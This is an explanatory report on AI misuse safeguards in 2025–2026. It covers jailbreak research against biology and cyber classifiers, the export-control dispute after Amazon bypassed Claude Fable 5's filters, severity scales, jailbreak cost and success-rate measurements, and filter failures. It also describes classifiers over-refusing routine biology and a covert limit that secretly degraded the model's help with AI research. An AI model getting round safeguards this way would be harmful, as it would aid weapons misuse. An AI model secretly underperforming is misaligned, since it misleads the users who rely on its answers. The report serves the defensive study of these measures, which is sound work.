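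The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using them scored 25.3%. The novices evidently didn't get all the help available, so people who learn to use models well may gain more than this study measured. Novices using models were also overconfident, since they were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% sure.

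Models gave no benefit on one task, a long exercise on designing a virus. Participants scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the advantage of having a model.

The study covers many more problems than Anthropic's 2025 trial of 24 people, which also found uplift from a model without safeguards. But six of the eight sets of problems depended on the same ten people, and everyone knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

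### What the novices reported about safeguards

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use of models in biology, which is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports.

The figure comes from notes that participants wrote after each task. The researchers had a language model read the notes and label any that described trouble with refusals or safety filters. The suggested topics included times when a model was unhelpful or frustrating, but the researchers didn't ask directly about safeguards. The 89.6% are therefore people who didn't mention a problem. Some may have met a refusal, rephrased the question and moved on without noting it.

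Many of the tasks were questions a legitimate biologist might also ask, such as why an experiment had failed. Anthropic's filters allowed much dual-use research in 2025, so a model's developer may have intended it to answer such questions. The answers are still a concern if they help novices as much as this study suggests, but the problem would then be what the developer chose to block, not the classifier's ability to block it.

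The study also provides little evidence about the strongest safeguards of the time. Claude Opus 4, which had Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, became available halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it.

When the researchers gave four models the virus-design exercise without a human participant, two refused most or all of the prompts. But a participant who was refused could have switched to another model in the same tool, so better safeguards at one company may make little difference.

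Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter attackers better than refusals, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. This would be a poor fit for filters with many false positives, because a wrongly flagged vaccine researcher might base an experiment on a convincing false answer, whereas a refusal would only take up some of their time.

### Watching for patterns

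In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had defeated leading classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it triggered a great many flags in the process. The institute's main advice to defenders is to look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because judging each request more accurately may not be enough.

Account review might have stopped this attack. The institute ran it from accounts exempt from bans, and it thinks so many flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned. A test of the classifier alone can therefore make the whole service look weaker than it is.

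For most users, the number of blocked requests is a good signal of whether someone is testing the filter. At the 0.05% rate that Anthropic reported for its newest classifiers, an ordinary user would be blocked about once in 2,000 requests, so a hundred blocks in a day would stand out. The number is a much worse signal for specialists. If a classifier wrongly blocked one in ten of a virologist's questions, a virologist who asked 50 questions a day would be blocked about 100 times in a working month. A developer that banned accounts based on the count alone would lose some of the users it most wants to keep, so reviewers also have to look at what the blocked requests have in common and whether they change in ways that suggest testing.

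## April to August 2026: releasing Claude Fable 5 behind filters

In early 2026, expert testers could still break the best classifiers if they had enough days or an automated attack. Anthropic nevertheless later released its most capable model to the public, relying largely on classifiers to block access to the model's most dangerous abilities.

Anthropic began more cautiously in April, when it decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model's capabilities had increased so much. Instead, it gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that this programme, Project Glasswing, started with 12 US technology and financial companies. They were to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers discovered them. About 40 more US software companies joined later.

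Restricting a model to trusted organisations requires some agreement on who can be trusted. Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and the government approved it. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the government suspected of ties to China. Other news reports named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such link. According to a source close to Anthropic, it quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The dispute damaged trust between Anthropic and US security agencies before Anthropic released its next model.

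### One model with two levels of protection

On June 9 Anthropic released that model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, which has the same trained parameters, was open to anyone but had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Another classifier looks for distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training a second model on its answers.

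Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a cyber filter with the same two stages as the company's January design, a probe followed by a separate classifier. When the filter flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal that includes a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

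The protection a fallback gives depends on how much less capable the fallback model is. In one test, Anthropic's models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, programs that use those flaws to break in. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so neither figure predicts success against a real user. Still, someone whom the filter sends to Opus 4.8 would succeed only about a tenth as often on this test. The protection shrinks whenever Anthropic replaces the fallback model with a better one.

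Fable 5's enlarged safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose, helps against jailbreaks as well as ordinary mistakes. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. A disguise that lowers every score by 0.3 would get a harmful request through if it normally scored 0.75, by reducing its score to 0.45. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.2, the filter blocks that disguised request. The disguise now works only for requests that would normally score below 0.5, most of which are harmless. But the filter also blocks every honest request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

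Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the margin to distinguish minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests inside the margin, or sometimes to ambiguous ones, and does not get help with the core harmful tasks. With a larger margin, more of the jailbreaks people discover should be minor.

The filter covered most of biology and chemistry. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. It said it broadened the filter because it was concerned that well-resourced groups would seek help with very risky biological research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

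Some of the evidence comes from an exercise described in the system card. Six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The result worried Anthropic because scarce expertise is one of the main obstacles to new biological weapons, though six pairs are too few to show that the model makes specialists unnecessary.

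Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not quite cross its threshold for help with such weapons, though it called this "a much less clear" judgement than for earlier models. Filters offer no protection once someone has the unprotected model, and Anthropic thought a highly capable state group could have a significant chance of getting it with a determined attempt, for example by stealing the parameters.

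### Eighteen days under export controls

Before the release, paid testers had found no universal jailbreak of the cyber safeguards in over 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Anthropic expected the classifiers to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts, and said that making a model completely resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

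Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At about 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which limit the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners.

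Anthropic now needed permission before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own employees and people living in the United States. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone. Herrera and Nolan describe the requirement as the first explicit US government limit on the release of a frontier AI model.

The government's case comes mostly from unnamed officials. They believed Amazon had accessed abilities of the underlying model that threatened national security, and at least five other companies had also called to raise concerns. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the workaround gave access to the model's full cyber abilities. If that were true, it would have been a very serious jailbreak.

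Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. One told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that the company knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Presidential adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the problem, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A senior official quoted by IAPP called the controls "a last resort" after hours of asking for cooperation.

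Anthropic disputes much of this. It says the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call gave no details of the problem and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues that the jailbreak was narrow and that recalling models over such findings would essentially stop new releases if the same standard applied across the industry. The UK AI Security Institute's test results give this argument some support, since by the end of 2025 its testers had found universal jailbreaks, which are broader, in every system they had tested.

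Anthropic then tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried could also write that code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models.

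This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the technique itself was harmless, because Anthropic reports no attempt to use it on flaws that only its strongest models can find. The technique might produce more than routine results on those harder targets, or the classifiers might stop it there.

The two sides also disagreed about what makes a jailbreak dangerous. Anthropic compared what came through the filter with what other models could do. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. That standard puts more weight on the abilities behind the filter, so even a minor jailbreak can be alarming. The worry is reasonable if minor jailbreaks often lead to more serious ones, but neither side published evidence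 on how often they do.

Most outside experts who commented publicly thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had read the Amazon report. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the response "seems way out of line" with the report. Hers is the most useful outside opinion on the technical question because she had seen the evidence, though Anthropic had chosen to show it to her.

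Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". In his view, it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially ones people use over the internet without receiving the model itself. His objection is to the legal tool the government chose, so it would stand even if the jailbreak had been severe.

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block new ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the safeguards were already strong when the government acted, and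 the researchers' assessment doesn't show how much the new classifier added.

Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that the company will also notify the government of malicious activity.

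### Where the line runs in cybersecurity

After the redeployment, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block. The list sorts requests into four categories by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
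| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to users it knows are legitimate |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, responding to an attack, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

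Even the prohibited category includes some tasks that defenders do regularly. Anthropic blocks them because they could cause so much harm and are common in real attacks. Much of the high-risk category is everyday work for security professionals.

Finding flaws appears in two categories. Anthropic calls a search "high-uplift" if it finds flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks that blocking Fable 5 from finding it mainly hurts defenders, because an attacker can use another model. If only Fable 5 can find it, a jailbreak would give an attacker an ability they couldn't get from other models.

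This means the high-uplift category shrinks as other models improve. Suppose Fable 5 can find 100 flaws in a large program and other available models can find 60 of them, leaving 40 in the high-uplift category. If other models can later find 90, only 10 remain, although neither Fable 5 nor the program has changed. Anthropic has since relaxed its rules in this direction, writing that the next version of Fable would allow searches for flaws in source code, as Opus 5 does. That version, Fable 5.1, came out on September 1, less than three months after Fable 5.

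A moving line avoids blocking useful work for no benefit, but a flaw doesn't become less dangerous because more models can find it, and it may become more dangerous. If every developer compares its model with its competitors', the least careful developer helps decide what the others allow. One company's release can then justify a more permissive filter at the next company, even if the total danger keeps growing.

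The line is also hard for a classifier to apply. A request to check code may contain the same words whether the code hides a simple mistake or a flaw that only a top expert would notice. The classifier may not be able to tell which until the model has found something, and then it has to estimate whether other models could have found it too. Anthropic uses a large safety margin partly to deal with this uncertainty.

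Anthropic applies a stricter rule to exploits, blocking their automatic generation whether or not other models can write them. The code that Fable 5 wrote for Amazon's researchers therefore seems to belong in the high-risk category of the published list. Anthropic called the jailbreak minor because every other model it tested could write the same code. Officials who thought the filter had missed something it was supposed to block had a point, even if the failure gave attackers little help.

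### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the dispute had been harder to resolve because companies and governments had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It drafted a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

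Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures and add up the scores.

| Measure | What it asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can do the same | It gives expert-level help that could cause severe harm |
| Breadth | How many different attacks or targets does it work for? | One flaw | Many kinds of attack |
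| Ease of weaponisation | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the assessors stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. The rule is necessary because the scores are added. On a scale where each step means several times more danger, adding scores is roughly like multiplying the quantities behind them. Zero capability gain should therefore mean zero danger, but adding a score of zero leaves the other three scores unchanged. Without the rule, a well-known, easy jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still be rated as serious.

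Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how the calculation changes over time. A jailbreak that got a model to find this software flaw just before its disclosure in December 2021 would have scored high on capability gain, but zero on breadth if it worked only for this flaw. The other two scores would have depended on how much skill an attacker needed to use the jailbreak and whether it was public.

The total might then have been moderate, although Log4Shell was a severe flaw in software used around the world. Anthropic therefore lets assessors raise the calculated level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is the discovery of a new critical flaw in widely used software, which Log4Shell was in December 2021. If someone used the same jailbreak to find Log4Shell today, the capability gain would be zero and the rating would be CJS-0, however many people knew the technique.

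Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic gives its highest rating, CJS-4, to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack. It gives its lowest, CJS-0, to an example of a common database attack that appears in ordinary tutorials.

If Anthropic's own tests are right, the jailbreak that led to the export controls would also have a capability gain of zero and a rating of CJS-0. If the government had accepted the scale in advance, it would probably have had no reason to act on that finding alone. But the rating depends on a comparison with other models, and in June only Anthropic had published one. Because Anthropic also wrote the scale, a rating is unlikely to settle a dispute with the government unless someone else does the scoring.

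Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises a similar concern about who should own the scale, and suggests an independent security organisation. Its author helped to found a competing scoring project, AIVSS, but the concern applies to any scale that one company controls. The post also compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has scored the severity of ordinary software flaws for nearly two decades. Many organisations used those scores to decide what to repair first, although the scores did not show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker could reach the affected system.

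Another weakness is that Anthropic's measures take little account of where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Resilient Cyber expects that companies using the models will have to add this information themselves, which most of them never did for software flaws.

### What honest users lost

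At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But the company had intentionally blocked almost every biology question, so people who worked in the field would trigger them far more often. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after the release, although Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterwards. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

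Some of the strongest complaints were about a restriction that users couldn't see. Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5 less helpful with developing other advanced AI models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), researchers protested that they could no longer tell whether the model was giving them its best answer. Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden restriction with a visible fallback.

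If the fallback is visible, attackers learn that they have triggered the filter, which may help them adjust their next attempt. Hiding it avoids this, but honest users then get worse answers and have no reason to doubt them. For a security team or a medical researcher, an unexplained error could do more harm than a refusal. The protests show that even people who generally supported strict safeguards would not accept that risk.

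After the repair in June, the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic classes as benign in its four categories. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Its 2025 test of rapid repairs had shown the same pattern. By Anthropic's account, the technique that the June repair blocked gave attackers almost no benefit. Programmers therefore faced more false alarms for a small gain in safety, though the repair also helped to get the model back.

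In August, Anthropic rewrote the plain-English rules that define what the biology classifier should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and asked a range of experts to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people understand laboratory results or symptoms and give doctors and nurses more support with clinical work.

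About 15 of every 100 biology requests that had triggered a fallback still did. Anthropic continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, so a virologist might find that little had changed, even though a student might hardly notice the filter any more. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% figure also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rates from before and after the change. A developer could get the same reduction in fallbacks by raising the threshold. The classifier probably did become more precise, because its rules were rewritten in detail, but the published figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came from greater precision and how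 much from a smaller safety margin.

Blocking professional biology deprives scientists of useful help, because the model is good at it. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had helped its protein designers do some parts of drug design about ten times faster. In August, Anthropic presented further results from its Mythos and Opus models in *Claude accelerates protein design*, and acknowledged that life science research tasks were still blocked in its most capable model. The company's scientists could do work with that model that most outside scientists could not. This may have been the safest way to begin, but it gives outside researchers a good reason to want another way to get access.

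### Trusted access in practice

Anthropic's proposed remedy is trusted access for verified users, which can lift one set of safeguards and leave others in place. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cyber restrictions, while the planned biology programme would remove the biology and chemistry restrictions but keep those on cybersecurity. A vaccine researcher, or someone who stole the researcher's account, would then gain no extra help with breaking into computers.

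At first this left large gaps in access. Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, but the company directed them to Opus 4.8, which was far worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits. In June Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers would get access to the stronger model within weeks. Two months later it was still saying it was committed to giving professional biologists access.

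Anthropic then introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. In September the programme was invitation-only, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, about a later model, invited life science researchers to apply. Security teams could also apply for advanced cyber abilities on several models, including the strongest. Applying still takes effort, and a small laboratory may find it harder than a large company to show that it is trustworthy.

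Verifying users gives a developer information that the text of a request can't provide, as Wybitul had argued in 2025. The export controls applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users those were, so it had to suspend the model for everyone. If it had already verified its users, it might have kept the model available to some of them. Verification would also have made it easier for a government to exclude people by nationality, including researchers doing legitimate work.

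Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from users who had not applied for extra access. It did this to investigate new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Businesses with confidential code or unpublished research had to accept the data retention or use a weaker model.

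When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, it also released it first to what it called a "small group of trusted partners", which allowed time for safety evaluations before the public could use it. OpenAI had agreed to delay the wider release at the government's request, reportedly because of similar concerns about cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models in the series, was better than OpenAI's earlier models at biology and cybersecurity tasks.

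A limited release gives the developer time to find weaknesses while few people can exploit them, whereas Anthropic had to repair Fable 5 after it was public. But a handful of vetted partners won't use a model the way the public does, so some jailbreaks and many false positives will appear only after a wider release. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

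Both companies said they wanted a repeatable process for future releases. Someone still has to decide who counts as trusted, and a company and a government can disagree about that, as they already had over the organisations Anthropic added to Glasswing.

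## July to December 2026: comparing developers and tracking safeguards after release

The dispute over Fable 5's suspension was hard to settle partly because outsiders had little basis for comparing companies' safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute had compared developers in 2025 without naming them. In the second half of 2026, several independent organisations published results for named models. One also began repeating its tests after release, because developers keep adjusting their filters.

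### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched a public ranking of safeguards on July 29, four weeks after Fable 5 returned. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) reports running the same automated attacks on four leading models under the same conditions. It used the attacks to seek help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

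FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each model. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic's first bounty programme was stricter and required one jailbreak to get answers to all ten questions.

| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
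|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for every domain tested, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found, probably more than $14,000 |

This kind of price depends on how much each attempt costs and how often attempts succeed. As a hypothetical example, if testing one attack costs $5 and one attack in 50 is universal, finding a universal attack costs $250 on average. If no attack works, the testers learn only that the price is above a certain level, which is why the table gives no exact figure for the two strongest models.

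The test used roughly 1,500 attacks, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave. Even if those were a random sample of the attacks the tools could produce, one in 500 of all such attacks might still be universal, because a sample of 1,500 would miss attacks that rare about 5% of the time. This calculation is only a rough guide because FAR.AI picked some of the attacks by expert judgement.

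Gleave says the test is deliberately easier to pass than it could be. It assumes an attacker who makes little effort, whereas a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held some attacks back and describes its leaderboard as a floor. The test can therefore identify clearly weak models, but a model that passes may still fail against a more skilled attacker.

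An expert's work might well cost less than the $14,000 figure. Even at $500 an hour, the six hours that the UK AI Security Institute needed to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards would cost $3,000.

The prices also don't account for false positives. Fable 5 was still blocking almost all biology requests in July, so some of its robustness may have come from blocking honest users too.

### Why the weakest capable model matters most

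An attacker who gets a refusal from one model can try another. For help that all four models could give, the attacker pays only the lowest of the four prices, $58. That price would not change if Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to break. If xAI raised Grok 4.5 to Fable 5's level, the attacker would switch to Gemini 3.1 Pro and pay less than $300. The operator of the covert platform in the chikungunya case had already built a way to switch models like this.

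This argument applies only to models capable enough for the task. If only Fable 5 can do something, breaking Grok 4.5 doesn't help an attacker, and access depends on the strength of Fable 5's filter. A strong filter on the most capable model therefore delays attackers until a less protected model catches up. FAR.AI's prices don't measure how much each model could help an attacker once broken, so they can't be used to estimate the length of that delay.

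FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already run defences against each one. This supports the UK institute's view that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts in. FAR.AI has proposed those defences as a minimum standard, which governments could use when deciding which models to buy.

Such a standard could close much of the gap between developers fairly quickly. It would help less against new attacks, because it includes only defences that somebody has already deployed. Developers that adopt these defences may also have to accept more false positives, as Anthropic did when it repaired Fable 5's cyber classifier.

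### Low failure rates and repeated attempts

Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests 54 models separately on chemical and biological weapons, and the company keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. The table gives its results for three models from November 2026. The last two columns show the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

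| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 51% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 69% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 95% | 96% |

The calculation uses the chance that every attempt fails. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

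1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For chemical weapons, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts is about 0.51 against GPT-6.2 Astra (1 − 0.986⁵⁰) and about 0.95 against Gemini 4 Neon (1 − 0.943⁵⁰). Each attempt is about a quarter as likely to succeed against Astra as against Neon, so an attacker needs roughly 50 attempts for an even chance against Astra and 12 against Neon.

Real attempts are not independent. Someone who sends much the same prompt twice will usually get the same result both times. In the extreme case, 1.4% of attacks always work and the others never do, so repeating a failed attack 50 times achieves nothing, and anyone who knows a working attack needs only one attempt. But an attacker who studies the refusals may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

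Success was uneven in Gray Swan's public red teaming. The 4,508 participants sent about 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. Only 1,179 people succeeded, with an average of about 133 breaks each. Practically everyone would have succeeded if each participant had sent 1,200 messages with an independent 2.8% chance per message. The successful participants must therefore have been more persistent, more skilled or both, and many of the others probably gave up early.

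A developer can limit the number of attempts by banning accounts. If it banned an account after ten attempts, the attacker would have, by the same formula, a 13% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards and a 44% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's. An attacker with five accounts would be back to 50 attempts, so bans work best when new accounts are expensive or hard to get. They also help more when the filter is strong, because a weak filter may fail before anyone notices the account.

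A single success may also yield only one of the many answers that a novice would need.

### Filters that change after release

Developers usually publish test results when they release a model, but they can change its classifiers at any time. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped run the 2026 study of novices, tracks such changes with a set of 542 prompts called BioTIER. Experts with doctorates wrote the prompts and sorted them into three tiers.

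| Tier | Content | What SecureBio thinks a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | The narrow set of topics with the highest risk | Refuse |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | Potentially risky research | Refuse general users but answer verified researchers |
| Related Biology | Harmless questions, some close to the boundary | Answer everyone |

SecureBio scores a model on how many prompts it refuses in the first two tiers and, separately, on how many it answers in the third. A developer that simply blocks more biology prompts will raise the first score but lower the second.

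SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two clear changes in the weeks before its publication on November 12. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5, while still refusing about 99% of the risky ones. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the risky prompts in early October and about 80% a month later. Most other models stayed steady.

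The Opus 5.5 result is useful because it covers both missed harmful requests and unanswered harmless ones, whereas Anthropic published no miss rates when it cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks in August. On SecureBio's prompts, Opus 5.5 became more helpful with almost no loss of caution, but it still failed to answer more than 40% of harmless questions.

Robustness to jailbreaks could have fallen even though the refusal score stayed stable. A developer that shrank its safety margin could still block nearly every openly dangerous prompt while letting more disguised ones through. Checking for this would require repeating jailbreak tests as regularly as SecureBio repeats BioTIER.

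The share of risky prompts that got past Grok 4.7's safeguards rose from 11.5% to about 20%. Honest users gained little in return, because the model was already answering about 97% of the harmless prompts.

SecureBio attributes both changes to the systems around the models, because the number of requests blocked by a separate layer had changed. It had seen a similar change in Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models FAR.AI broke. That model's refusals of risky prompts rose from 46% to 74% between two runs, and nearly all the refusals in the later run came from a separate block rather than the model's own answer. A model's protection can get much better or worse while its name and abilities stay the same. FAR.AI's prices therefore apply only to the safeguards in place when it ran its tests.

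### Routine questions that look more dangerous than risky ones

Filters can also refuse harmless requests more often than risky ones. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, by the biology software company LatchBio, recounts the company's test of services from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on a benchmark called BiosecBench-Refusal. All four tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than red-team tasks with a hidden biological risk.

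The two benchmarks contain different kinds of danger, which may explain why this seems to conflict with Opus 5.5's 99% refusal rate on risky prompts. In LatchBio's risky tasks, the danger lay in technical details that a classifier had to interpret. Filters may reliably stop openly dangerous requests but often miss concealed ones. If so, they would stop novices more reliably than experts, who know how to make dangerous work look ordinary.

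The companies' services don't reveal which layer caused a refusal, so LatchBio also tested six open classifiers separately on 33 risky and 40 routine tasks. Llama Guard 4 caught the largest share of the risky tasks, 76%, but it also blocked 55% of the routine ones. Five of the six classifiers blocked work on a gene drive to control malaria, and four blocked an Ebola diagnostic test. LatchBio suspects that the classifiers were reacting to the names of diseases.

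Mistral's Shieldstral gives each request a score and lets the developer choose the threshold above which requests are blocked. Its average score was 0.072 for routine tasks and 0.005 for risky ones. A randomly chosen risky task would score higher than a randomly chosen routine one about 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. Changing the threshold can't correct this ordering. Lowering it enough to catch 24% of the risky tasks meant blocking more than half of the routine ones.

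Another classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, writes out its reasoning, which mentioned dual use in most trials. Yet it classified the request as harmless in 84% of the trials with risky tasks. The policy evidently didn't help much when the classifier couldn't identify what the biology was for. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt predicted this kind of failure in 2023.

Only Llama Guard 4 explicitly lists biological weapons among the harms it covers, and 73 tasks is a small sample. LatchBio warns against applying these results to the large developers' complete systems, which also check answers and use other signals. The finding about those developers' own services matters more because it suggests that their extra safeguards had not fully solved the problem.

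### 133 million exchanges without a biology classifier

Some requests never reach a classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in coverage on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from those platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

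The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so account reviewers received no warnings. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and many could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these companies before April 2026.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, and 62 came from other sources.

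This is fairly reassuring, since 62 transcripts is very few among 133 million exchanges. But like any filter that relies only on text, the review could miss a project spread over many harmless-looking questions. It also couldn't show what a red teamer intended, and Anthropic thought a red-teaming job was one way an attacker could have got in. The review found little sign of misuse but can't rule it out.

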